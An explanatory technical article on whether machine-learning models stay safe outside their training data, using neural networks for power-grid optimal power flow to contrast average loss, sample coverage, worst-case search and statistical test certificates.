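# Safe behaviour beyond the training set: coverage gaps, reweighting the worst data points and worst-case search

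## What training minimises and what a safety requirement asks

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. Developers choose a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a computer tunes those numbers until the function's outputs on the examples are close to the desired ones. Such functions, called models, now steer vehicles, stand in for slow engineering calculations and write text. Many of these jobs come with a safety requirement. A car must not hit a pedestrian, a power line must not carry more than its rating, and a chatbot must not help someone build a weapon. The examples are finite but the situations a model may meet are effectively endless, so a model can satisfy the requirement on every example and still break it somewhere else. Research on safe behaviour beyond the training set studies how large this gap is and how to close it.

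### Loss, training set and distribution

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual set-up, in which a training set holds n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input and each y is the output that some unknown function gives for it. A single input can be large; one high-definition camera frame has more than six million pixel values. The goal of training is a model f that approximates the unknown function. A loss ℓ measures how far the model's output is from the right one, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the mean loss over the n pairs, called the average risk on the training set, as small as possible.

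Developers value the training set mainly as a sample. They assume that inputs come from a distribution P, which assigns a probability to each region of possible inputs, and they hope that a model with a low mean loss on the sample will also have a low mean loss over P. Paterson and colleagues describe such generalisation as the central aim of machine learning. A test set, drawn from P and kept out of training, is a useful check on generalisation, but the test result is usually also a mean.

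### The running example: a neural network for a power grid

Grid operators must repeatedly decide how much each power station should produce. They need the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand without pushing any generator or line past its limits, a problem called optimal power flow. Solving it for thousands of possible conditions takes time, so engineers train neural networks to imitate the solver.

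Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, did this for model grids of 9 to 300 buses, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect. The network takes the demand at each load as input and proposes an output for every generator except the slack generator, which makes up any difference between total demand and the other generators' proposed output. Each load can vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. Together these ranges form the input domain X, the set of inputs on which the network must behave safely. The 118-bus grid has 99 loads, so its input domain is a 99-dimensional box. Venzke and colleagues drew 100,000 demand patterns from the box, solved each with a conventional solver, and trained the network on 80% of the results by minimising the mean squared error.

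Safety is measured by a second number, the violation function v(x, f(x)), which is the largest violation of any generator or line limit across the whole grid. A generator's violation is the number of megawatts by which its proposed output lies above its maximum or below its minimum. A line's violation is the number of megawatts by which the resulting flow exceeds its rating. Each violation is zero when the limit holds, so v(x, f(x)) is positive exactly when the proposal breaks the safety requirement.

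The loss compares the network's proposal with the solver's answer, while the violation function compares that proposal with physical limits. The cheapest solution usually runs some generators or lines exactly at their limits, so even a small error in the wrong direction can cause an overload. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025), which uses a more detailed model of the grid, likewise warns that small approximation errors can break voltage, current or generator limits.

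### Three requirements

A developer could demand any of the following from the network.

| Requirement | Formula | Meaning for the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) ≤ ε | Over the training set, proposals are close to the solver's answers on average |
| Training-point | v(xᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ≤ 0 for every i from 1 to n | No demand pattern in the training set leads to an overload |
| Domain | v(x, f(x)) ≤ 0 for every x in X | No demand pattern in the box leads to an overload |

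The domain requirement is that worst-case risk, the maximum of the violation v over a stated set of inputs X, must not exceed zero. Giraud and colleagues write this as f(x) ∈ F for all x ∈ X, where F is the set of outputs that satisfy every limit.

A low average error does not guarantee that the network meets the safety requirement even at every training point. Suppose a network matches the solver on 79,999 of 80,000 training points but proposes 100 MW too much for one generator on the last. The mean squared error for that generator is 100²/80,000 = 0.125, the same as if the network had been wrong by about a third of a megawatt at every point, so the loss alone would not reveal the overload.

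Zero loss and no broken limits on the training set also don't guarantee that a network stays within the limits across the whole domain. Suppose a grid has one load, between 60 and 100 MW, with a training example at every whole megawatt, and a network is exactly right at all 41 of them. Its output could be altered by adding a narrow spike that starts at 80.1 MW, peaks at 80.5 and returns to zero at 80.9. A network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, can produce this spike with three extra units. The altered network gives the same outputs as before at the training points, so its loss is still zero and it still breaks no limit there. But for demand near 80.5 MW it can overload the generator, and a taller spike makes the overload larger.

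Trained networks rarely contain anything so contrived, and how badly they fail between their training points has to be measured. In the 118-bus grid studied by Venzke and colleagues, the generator violation averaged about 8 MW over the test samples, but it reached 149 MW on the worst of all the samples and 998 MW on the worst input in the domain.

Many developers of grid networks add the violation to the loss, so that training penalises overloads as well as inaccuracy. This helps with the training-point requirement. But as Giraud and colleagues stress, the penalty applies only at the sampled points, so it would not penalise the spike.

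If the training inputs all lie in X, a model that meets the domain requirement also meets the training-point requirement, but it may still be inaccurate. For example, a car that never leaves its parking space will hit no pedestrians, but it imitates a driver very poorly. A useful model therefore has to meet both the average requirement and the domain requirement.

### Distribution shift

Average risk depends on the distribution of inputs. If the inputs in use come from a distribution Q that differs from the training distribution P, the average can change greatly while the model stays the same. Suppose a model has a loss of 100 in a region that holds one input in a thousand under P, and no loss elsewhere. Its average risk is 0.1, but if half of the inputs in use fall in that region, its average risk is 50. This change between training and use is called distribution shift. An introductory brief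 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines robustness in terms of this shift, as the ability to keep within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings.

On the grid, a shift can happen without any input leaving the domain. Giraud and colleagues drew their demand patterns with a correlation of 0.75 between loads, because real loads tend to rise and fall together. The data therefore contain few patterns in which one town is near its minimum and its neighbour near its maximum. Those patterns are still inside the box, and they could become common if a large factory closed for a week.

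The domain requirement does not depend on a distribution, so a distribution shift can break it only by carrying inputs outside X. Venzke and colleagues stopped at 100% of maximum load because above that level there is often no set of generator outputs that respects all the limits, and the operator would have to cut some customers off. That boundary is sensible for a study, but it leaves the network's behaviour in those abnormal hours without any guarantee, so choosing X is a safety decision.

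### Driving controllers and language models

For a self-driving car, the natural unit of input is a whole scenario, a sequence of events on the road. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan et al., 2025) assigns each scenario a 1 if it is unsafe, for instance because of a collision, and a 0 if it is safe. A graded violation function could subtract the smallest gap the car kept from the smallest gap it should keep. The domain is every scenario in which the car has to drive, across cities, weather and the behaviour of other road users. Unlike in the grid example, the car's actions affect what it meets next, so the distribution of scenarios depends partly on the controller, and retraining the controller changes its inputs even if nothing about the roads has changed.

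With a language model, the input is a prompt and the violation is harmful output. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes this using a model M that receives an input x and a detector C that returns 1 if the action M(x) would lead to large-scale harm. The domain is all possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of length 100 alone.

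The larger difference from the power grid is in the violation function. Anyone with the line ratings can compute an overload, but deciding whether a text is harmful takes judgement. The Alignment Research Center admits it does not know how to build a detector that would catch nearly all catastrophes and still allow a useful model. So for language models, even the training-point requirement depends on an imperfect measurement of harm.

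### Why safety may need the whole domain

Inaccuracies mostly cancel out or add up slowly. An operator who overpays for electricity by one per cent in one hour loses a little money, and the average over the year is what matters. But if one bad output can kill someone or do irreversible damage, thousands of good outputs do not make up for it. Scale makes this worse, because a model that fails on one prompt in a million and answers a billion prompts a day fails about a thousand times a day.

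An attacker may also search for inputs that cause failure, whereas a failure probability assumes that inputs arrive without regard to whether they do. Having found such an input, the attacker can use it repeatedly or publish it, so its rarity under P offers no protection. The Alignment Research Center points out that users may search for harmful inputs with more resources than the developer used before release. Giraud and colleagues also include adversarial inputs among the cases that a guarantee for a grid network should cover.

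### The case for an acceptable failure probability

Most engineers, for good reasons, do not aim to meet the domain requirement. He and colleagues argue that proving a complex system safe in every scenario is impractical because the computation grows too large and the methods that remain feasible are too conservative. They note that after decades of work, nobody can prove that a self-driving car will never crash. They propose instead to prove that the probability of failure under the distribution of scenarios is below a threshold. They cite thresholds of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft, 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects, and 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population" for car crashes, a level that half of the respondents in a survey found acceptable.

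Others who study small disturbances to a model's input reach a similar position. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, considers the likelihood of failure under random disturbances a more practical measure than the worst case. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes ordinary training as accurate but brittle and worst-case training as robust but conservative, and proposes robustness to most disturbances as a middle course. Conservatism can make a system less useful; for example, a self-driving car that allows for every possible movement of every pedestrian may hardly move.

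Aviation is the usual model for probability targets, but its rules also include worst-case requirements. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance on aircraft systems, sets the well-known 10⁻⁹ target for failures that would cause multiple deaths. Under the same guidance, designers should also assume that any single component will fail, "regardless of its probability", and make sure that no such failure is catastrophic, which is a worst-case requirement over a finite list of parts. The FAA's definition of the external events that an analysis must consider, such as gusts and bird strikes, excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts.

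So a probability target suits a valve or a sensor, whose failures nobody deliberately triggers and whose operating conditions engineers know from long experience. It suits a publicly available language model much less well, since anyone can type anything into it. He and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They recommend treating the parts of the environment that respond to the system, such as human users, as adversarial within limits set by law and domain knowledge, and evaluating the risk in "reasonable worst cases".

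### What assurance guidance requires of training data

The University of York has published some of the most detailed guidance for developers who must justify a learned system to a regulator. Its *Sufficiency of training data* states that the data must give "sufficient coverage of all operating scenarios" in the defined environment. It adds that the model must not fit the training data so closely that it generalises badly, which developers should show by comparing performance on test and training data. A practical companion with the same title, by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, says a good data set should be relevant (German road signs are unsuitable for a car on British roads), accurate in measurement and labelling, balanced between classes, and complete. Completeness is closest to the domain requirement, since it concerns how samples spread across the input domain and whether suitable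 combinations of features are present.

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a camera system that detects stop signs. They list six features of the road scene: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration of the sign and damage to it. Each has three or four levels, and the data must include every viable combination, of which there are at most 1,728. In their example, the data contain too few images with heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones.

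This discipline would catch many gross omissions, but it falls well short of the domain requirement. One combination of levels, such as medium fog with a half-hidden sign, covers an immense number of different images, and each sample is only one of them. Comparing test and training performance usually means comparing two averages. The safety requirements in the example are also rates. The system must detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, and report a sign that is not there in fewer than 1%. A car could miss one sign in twenty completely and still comply if the 95% is an average over all frames, but not if it applies to each sign separately. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that complete coverage in verification "is unlikely to be possible for most real-world systems", and they recommend mathematical proof as a supplement where the model is small enough.

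Researchers use three main methods to try to get more out of training than good data alone can give. Reweighting gives more weight in the loss to the training points where the model does worst. Adversarial training searches for inputs where the current model fails, then trains the model on them. A certified bound is a proven upper limit on the violation over a whole region of inputs, and Giraud and colleagues put such a bound into the training loss.

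## Why samples cannot fill a high-dimensional input space

All three methods start from a finite training set, and how much of the input domain such a set can cover depends mainly on the number of input dimensions. For a power grid, this is the number of loads. With three loads, 100,000 well-placed samples leave only small gaps, but with 99 loads, the largest gap is no smaller than the one a single sample would leave.

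### The covering radius

If we rescale each of the d input variables to run from 0 to 1, the input domain X becomes the unit cube in d dimensions. For a load, 0 then stands for 60% of its maximum and 1 for 100%. We define the distance between two points as the largest difference in any one coordinate. The covering radius r of a training set is the largest distance from any point of X to its nearest training point.

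The points within distance r of a training point form a cube with sides of length 2r and volume (2r)^d. Together, N such cubes have a volume of at most N(2r)^d. They can cover the unit cube, whose volume is 1, only if

N(2r)^d ≥ 1, and therefore r ≥ 1/(2N^(1/d)).

Suppose every point in the unit cube must lie within r of some sample in each coordinate. With 100,000 samples, r must be at least 0.011 in 3 dimensions, 0.29 in 21 and 0.47 in 199. A single sample at the centre of the cube already achieves 0.5 in any number of dimensions.

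Coverage is worse than the volume bound alone implies, because that bound assumes the small cubes fit together without overlapping or sticking out. The unit cube has 2^d corners, and any two of them differ by 1 in at least one coordinate, so no training point can be closer than 0.5 to both. A covering radius below 0.5 therefore requires a separate training point for each corner, or at least 131,072 points in 17 dimensions. *Making good grids* (LaValle, 2020) gives the general bound r ≥ 1/(2⌊N^(1/d)⌋), where the brackets mean rounding down. A regular grid with a point at the centre of each cell attains this bound.

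| Loads (d) | Volume bound on r, 100,000 points | Best possible r, 100,000 points | Points needed for r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 125 |
| 21 | 0.29 | 0.5 | 4.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 99 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁹ |
| 199 | 0.47 | 0.5 | 1.2 × 10¹³⁹ |

However engineers choose 100,000 demand patterns for a grid with 99 loads, some other pattern within the loads' ranges differs from each of them in at least one load, by at least half that load's range. For a load that varies between 60 and 100 MW, half the range is 20 MW.

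Random samples do worse still. On average, Nr^d of them fall within distance r of a given corner. With 99 loads, this number reaches one only at r = 0.89, so even the training pattern closest to "every load at its maximum" typically has some load only about a tenth of the way up its range.

### When samples do prove safety

A gap between samples is harmless if the violation cannot rise much inside it. To make this precise, let g(x) be a signed version of the violation function v(x, f(x)). Unlike v, g continues below zero once every limit holds and measures headroom, so g = −5 means that the nearest limit is 5 MW away. Suppose that g changes by at most L per unit of distance:

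|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L · distance(x, y).

Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. If g is below −Lr at every training point, where r is the covering radius, the whole domain is safe. To prove this, take any input x in X. Some training point xᵢ lies within distance r of it, so

g(x) ≤ g(xᵢ) + Lr < −Lr + Lr = 0.

This proof covers infinitely many inputs with a finite number of checks, but it requires headroom of more than Lr at every training point. The physics of the grid gives a rough minimum for L. Raising all loads on the 9-bus grid from 60% to 100% of their maximum is a move of one unit of distance, and it increases demand by 126 MW. Three generators have to supply this, so at least one must change its output by 42 MW or more. With r = 0.011, that generator needs about half a megawatt of headroom. On the 118-bus grid, the same move adds 1,697 MW shared among 19 generators, so L is at least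 89 for one of them. With r = 0.5, the headroom rises to 45 MW. A trained network's output can change much faster than these minimums, in which case it needs more headroom.

The cheapest solution usually has no headroom, so even a perfect imitation of it would fail the test, however many samples were used. Developers could train on solutions computed with tighter limits, but that would make the electricity cost more.

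More data cannot make up for a large L either. With headroom h, the condition requires r < h/L, which takes more than (L/2h)^d samples. Doubling L multiplies this number by 2^d, which is 8 for three loads and about 6 × 10²⁹ for 99.

### Limits on any learning algorithm

In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) studied how many samples any algorithm, however clever, needs to reproduce an unknown function closely at every input, including those in the gaps between samples. In their setting, the function is a ReLU network of known size with bounded weights, and the algorithm may choose each sample after seeing the function's values at the previous ones.

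The proof uses the same kind of spike as the one-load example in the previous section. Networks of this size can produce a narrow bump anywhere in the cube, and by a volume argument, at least one such bump avoids every sample. The algorithm then receives the same values whether the function is that bump or zero everywhere, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. For 15 inputs, seven layers, weights up to 2 and an allowed error of 1/1024, the bound is about 10¹⁶⁰ samples. If only the mean squared error had to be small, the number of samples would grow as a power of d rather than exponentially.

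The gap between average and largest error also appears in practice, even with one input variable. Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy function and found an average error of 0.0028 but a largest error of 0.19, about 70 times as great.

Their theorem shows that every algorithm fails on at least one function in the class, but they leave open whether every algorithm fails on typical functions. Prior knowledge can remove the difficulty. For example, if we know the function is a polynomial in one variable with degree below m, then m samples determine it exactly.

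The no-free-lunch theorems are an older and broader argument against learning from samples. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes two of them. David Wolpert proved that every learner gets 50% of unseen examples right when averaged over all possible ways of assigning two labels to the inputs. In most of those labellings, the training labels carry no information about the other labels. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David proved that for every learner there is a task on which it does badly while some other learner does perfectly.

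Goldblum and colleagues answer that real tasks are not random labellings. They used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets far more than random labels would allow, and found that language models prefer simple sequences even before training. This is a convincing reason to expect low average error on real tasks, but it does not extend to the worst case. Their simplicity-based guarantees limit the expected loss, and the researchers distinguish the theorems' hard tasks from individual adversarial or unfamiliar inputs on which a trained model fails. The spike in the one-load example needed only three extra units, so a preference for simple networks would be a weak defence against it.

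In *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024) look for a requirement between the average and the worst case. They accept that minimising worst-case risk from observations is generally impossible without seeing every input-output pair, so they instead ask for low average error under every distribution that is spread widely enough over the domain. If a developer can reach the same error with any training distribution, the uniform one is the best choice for meeting this requirement.

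Even so, the protection weakens quickly as dimensions are added. Suppose all 99 loads move into the upper halves of their ranges. That region makes up 2⁻⁹⁹ of the box, so a network could fail on every input in it and still have an error rate of about 10⁻³⁰ over the whole box.

### The measured gap on seven power grids

Venzke and colleagues measured how trained networks behave between samples, whereas these theorems concern what could happen there. They describe their method as the first to give exact worst-case guarantees for networks that solve this problem. They chose 100,000 demand patterns per grid by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each load's range into equal slices and takes one value from each, so their data were close to the uniform sample that Loukas and colleagues recommend.

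Each network had three hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. A unit is off when its input is negative and on otherwise, and once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function. Venzke and colleagues therefore gave each unit an on/off variable and wrote the search for the largest violation as a mixed-integer linear program, which standard software can solve to a proven optimum. To keep the problem small, they set 80% of the weights to zero during training. A laptop then took about five minutes per network.

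They trained five networks for each grid and averaged the results. The table compares the largest violation over all 100,000 samples with the largest violation the optimiser found anywhere in the box.

| Grid | Loads | Generators: samples (MW) | Generators: whole box (MW) | Ratio | Lines: samples (MW) | Lines: whole box (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-bus | 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
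| 30-bus | 21 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 39-bus | 21 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 5.2 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57-bus | 42 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118-bus | 99 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162-bus | 113 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 6.9 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
| 300-bus | 199 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 7.7 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

The samples came close to finding the worst case with three loads, but with 199 loads the worst case they found was only about an eighth as large as the true one. The largest discrepancy was for the lines of the 118-bus grid, where the true maximum was 32.7 times the sampled one. On the same grid, the worst generator violation was nearly a quarter of the maximum total load. The optimiser also proved that no demand pattern in the box overloads a line on the 57-bus grid, which samples alone could not have shown.

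The word "exact" is slightly too strong because Venzke and colleagues simplified the optimisation. When a unit was always on or always off across the dataset, they fixed it in that state, which removed more than half of the on/off variables. If such a unit switched in a corner of the input space that no sample reached, the optimiser would miss that corner. The violations in the table are real, but the true maxima could be higher.

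Factors other than dimension may also affect the gap. The 30-bus and 39-bus grids both have 21 loads, but their generator ratios are 2.1 and 5.2. The 39-bus grid has ten generators, compared with two in the 30-bus grid, and its maximum load is 22 times as large. All the networks had the same number of hidden units, which had to produce two outputs on the 9-bus grid and 56 on the 300-bus grid. The line ratios follow no steady trend with the number of loads. The results from the seven grids are consistent with the covering argument, but a clean test would vary only the number of loads.

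The worst inputs lay at the boundary of the box, which helps explain why sampling missed them. The box allows total demand to be anywhere from 60% to 100% of the maximum. If the 99 loads of the 118-bus grid were equal in size, though, total demand in nearly all of the 100,000 samples would fall between 75% and 85%, because high and low loads largely cancel out. In all but about three of those samples, at least one load would be close to a limit (within 5% of its range), but samples hardly ever push most of the loads the same way at once.

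Such extremes affect the slack generator most, because the errors of all the other generators add up there. It had the worst generator violation in 18 of the 35 networks.

Venzke and colleagues also found a partial remedy: training on a wider domain than the one in which the network will work. They kept the networks trained on loads from 60% to 100% but searched for the worst case only between 68% and 92%. On the three grids they tested, every worst-case figure fell below a fifth of its original value. For the 118-bus grid, the narrower range contains about 10⁻²² of the volume of the full training domain, so almost certainly none of the training samples lay inside it. The networks still behaved much better there, which shows that dense coverage is not the only route to safety. Widening the training domain is not always practical, because above 100% load there is often no valid solution for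 the network to learn from.

Later measurements gave violations of a similar size. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis, 2021) trained smaller networks on fewer solved examples and found worst generator violations of 365 MW on the 39-bus grid, 572 MW on the 118-bus grid and 1,725 MW on the 162-bus grid. The paper then added a penalty for breaking generator limits, applied at the training points and at 50,000 further demand patterns without solved answers. With a steep, exponential penalty, the three figures fell to 144, 177 and 672 MW.

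On the 118-bus grid, the same penalty raised the average generator violation from 0.66 to 3.23 MW. A developer who chose between the two networks by average violation would have picked the one with the larger maximum violation.

### Data that occupy only part of the space

Real data often occupy only a thin part of the cube, whereas the covering argument treats every point in it as a possible input. Random pixel values, for example, almost never look like a photograph. If a few underlying variables, such as viewpoint and lighting, determine most of an image, the data lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. The manifold hypothesis is that real data have this structure, and the number of underlying variables is called the intrinsic dimension.

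Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of image datasets from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 pixel values each, their estimates ranged from 26 to 43. They also trained classifiers on artificial images for which they could set the number of underlying variables. The classifiers needed more samples when the images had more underlying variables, but enlarging the images without adding variables made little difference.

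The reply is right about average accuracy, and it greatly reduces the dimension that matters, but the number of samples needed still grows exponentially with that dimension. In a 26-dimensional cube, a covering radius below 0.5 requires 2²⁶, or about 67 million, points, while ImageNet has about a million training images. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) gives a similar result for network size. When data lie on a k-dimensional surface, a network whose size grows exponentially with k, rather than with the number of pixels, is large enough to classify robustly.

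The reply also assumes that inputs stay on the surface. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) considers an attacker who can move an input a small distance off the surface. The classifier then has to be right throughout a thin tube around the surface, which has as many dimensions as the full space. Small balls around a fixed set of samples cover a share of the tube that shrinks towards zero as the number of directions off the surface grows. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) uses this to explain why networks can be accurate on natural data and still be easy to fool, since it is much easier to be accurate on the surface than throughout the tube.

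*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) explains how this happens in a simple case, where the data lie on a flat surface and only the network's first layer is trained. Each training step changes a unit's weights only along directions that occur in the data. In all other directions, the weights keep their random initial values, so the output varies there for reasons unrelated to the data. When there are many such directions, a small change to an input along them can reverse the network's decision, and the same change works for many inputs.

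Smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights made these networks more robust, so some of the weakness comes from the training method rather than a shortage of samples. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) finds that low-dimensional structure can ease the conflict between accuracy and robustness in two simple models of classification.

The low-dimensional reply therefore holds when the intrinsic dimension is small for the amount of data, the inputs in use come from the same source as the training data, and nothing pushes them off the surface. A camera in a factory with fixed lighting may come close to meeting these conditions, but a public chatbot does not. On a power grid, loads tend to move together, so describing ordinary demand may well take far fewer than 99 variables. But a developer who relies on this has replaced the box with a smaller input domain and must show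 that demand will stay inside it.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

People often say that neural networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly, which suggests that a model is safe as long as new inputs fall between the training points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) tested this using the usual geometric definition. A model interpolates when a new input falls inside the convex hull of the training data, which is the smallest convex region containing all the points, and extrapolates when the input falls outside. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

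In high dimensions, almost all new points fall outside the convex hull of the samples. If points are drawn uniformly from a ball and there are fewer than about 2^(d/2)/d samples, the chance that a new point lies in the hull tends to zero as the dimension d grows. In 100 dimensions, this threshold is about 11 trillion samples. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the intuition, which is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional region lies near its boundary.

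A low intrinsic dimension need not make new points more likely to fall inside the hull of the training data. A curve is one-dimensional, but if it bends through 100 dimensions, its hull is 100-dimensional. Balestriero and colleagues also tested the internal features of a trained image network. Using just 30 of its 512 features, they found that 1% of ImageNet test images and none of those from CIFAR, a set of small photographs, fell inside the hull of the training images. They concluded that extrapolation in this sense is a poor guide to whether a model will generalise, since such networks classify test images well.

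Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that earlier work had measured in the wrong space. He compressed the activity of a network's last hidden layer to a few numbers and checked whether the network could still classify from them. Four to eight numbers were enough to keep its accuracy on handwritten digits and small photographs, and most test images lay inside the hull of the training images in that compressed space. However, *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classification requires substantial extrapolation even in a 64-dimensional feature space.

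Both sides accept that hulls miss nearly everything in high dimensions, but they differ over which space matters. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to training points predicts accuracy better than being inside the hull. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) likewise treats closeness to densely sampled data as the better sign of accuracy. It adds a third case, hyperpolation, for inputs outside the subspace that contains the data, such as the pushed inputs that Melamed and colleagues studied.

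An input outside the hull of the training data can be treated as a warning, but being inside the hull does not guarantee that a safety requirement holds. Random samples almost never land exactly on the boundary of the box, so the worst inputs that Venzke and colleagues found there lay outside the hull of their training data. But the spike in the one-load example can overload the generator even though it lies well inside the hull, between training points at 80 and 81 MW.

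## What test results on random samples can certify

Random tests can put an upper limit on how often a model will fail in use, although they cannot rule out a spike in the violation between the tested inputs. Suppose a developer tests a trained model on n inputs drawn independently from a distribution P, and the model has an unknown probability p of breaking the safety requirement on each one. For the grid network, p is the probability that a demand pattern x drawn from P gives a positive violation v(x, f(x)). The developer can calculate an upper limit on p from the number of failures in the n tests.

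### No failures in n tests

One test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Its probability drops to 5% when

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

If p were above 3/n, fewer than one in 20 such runs would be clean. After a clean run, a developer can therefore state with 95% confidence that p is at most 3/n. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

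| Tests without a failure | Certified limit on p (95% confidence) | Failures a day at that limit, with 100 million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

Certifying a failure rate of at most one in a million takes about three million clean tests, meaning tests without a failure. At 100 million uses a day, that rate still allows 100 failures a day. Certifying at most one failure a day takes as many clean tests as there are uses in three days, whatever the volume of use. Certifying the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour would take three billion clean flight hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

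On the 57-bus grid, the optimiser ruled out line overloads across the whole box. Venzke and colleagues also left 20,000 demand patterns out of training. If we treat these as independent draws, testing on them alone would certify only that the probability of an overload is below 1.5 in 10,000.

### Some failures in n tests

A single failure among the n tests raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to 6.3/n. For larger counts, there is a simple general formula, due to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding. Let Xᵢ be 1 if test i fails and 0 if it passes, and let k be the number of failures. For any positive s and t, Markov's inequality gives

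P(p − k/n ≥ t) ≤ e^(−snt) · E[e^(s Σ(p − Xᵢ))].

Because the tests are independent, the expectation is a product of n factors, and Hoeffding proved that each factor is at most e^(s²/8). The right-hand side is then at most e^(−snt + ns²/8), which is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

p ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With 50 failures in 10,000 tests, the observed failure rate is 0.5%. Hoeffding's formula adds a margin of 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, which gives an upper limit of 1.7% on the true rate. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives a limit of about 0.63%. Hoeffding's limit is looser because the formula allows for any results between 0 and 1, so it can also be used for average risk when the loss has a known range.

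The formula works poorly for rare failures because its margin shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tests. Certifying a failure rate of at most one in a million would take 1.5 trillion tests, even if none failed.

### What the certificate covers

All of these limits concern a probability under P, so a model can satisfy them and still fail every time on certain inputs, such as the worst demand pattern on the 118-bus grid. They also do not cover inputs chosen by an attacker. A later section describes some work that combines a probability of this kind with a worst-case bound for controllers that steer by camera.

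When the input distribution shifts from P to Q, a failure probability of p can rise to at most cp, provided no region of inputs is more than c times as likely under Q as under P. With c = 1,000, a failure rate of one in a million could rise to one in a thousand. Without a known upper bound on c, test results on samples from P give no upper bound on the failure rate under Q.

The calculation also assumes that the developer finalised the model before drawing the tests. Retraining on a discovered failure produces a different model, which needs fresh tests. Choosing among many models on the same tests weakens the result, because testing more models makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. If a developer tests K models on the same n inputs and releases one that passes them all, the limit becomes ln(20K)/n, which is 7.6/n for 100 models.

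Finally, the tests must detect failures reliably. If a harm detector for a language model misses half of the harmful outputs, a run of n sampled outputs with no detected failures certifies only that the rate of harmful outputs is below 6/n.

### A 5% guarantee from 30 dangerous examples

Dangerous situations are rare and expensive to collect, so a developer may have only a few dozen with which to check a warning system. If a fixed system sounds the alarm in all 30 dangerous situations tested, the developer can use the exact formula to certify only that it misses fewer than 9.5% of such situations. Certifying a miss rate below 5% takes 59 dangerous situations without a miss.

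Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, nevertheless obtained a 5% guarantee from about 30 dangerous examples. Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that ranks a new case among earlier ones. In their driving application, a simulator predicts where nearby cars will be, and the predicted distance to the nearest one is the safety score. The developer records this score for past situations in which another car did come too close. With 30 such examples and a 5% target, the system issues a warning unless a new situation's score is higher than all 30.

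If the new situation is dangerous, it and the 30 examples make 31 dangerous situations, each equally likely to have the highest score. The system misses the new one if its score is the highest, which has probability 1/31, or 3.2%. The general rule lets the system stay silent when the new score is higher than roughly a share 1 − ε of the scores of M dangerous examples. Luo and colleagues proved that this rule misses at most a share ε + 1/(M + 1) of dangers.

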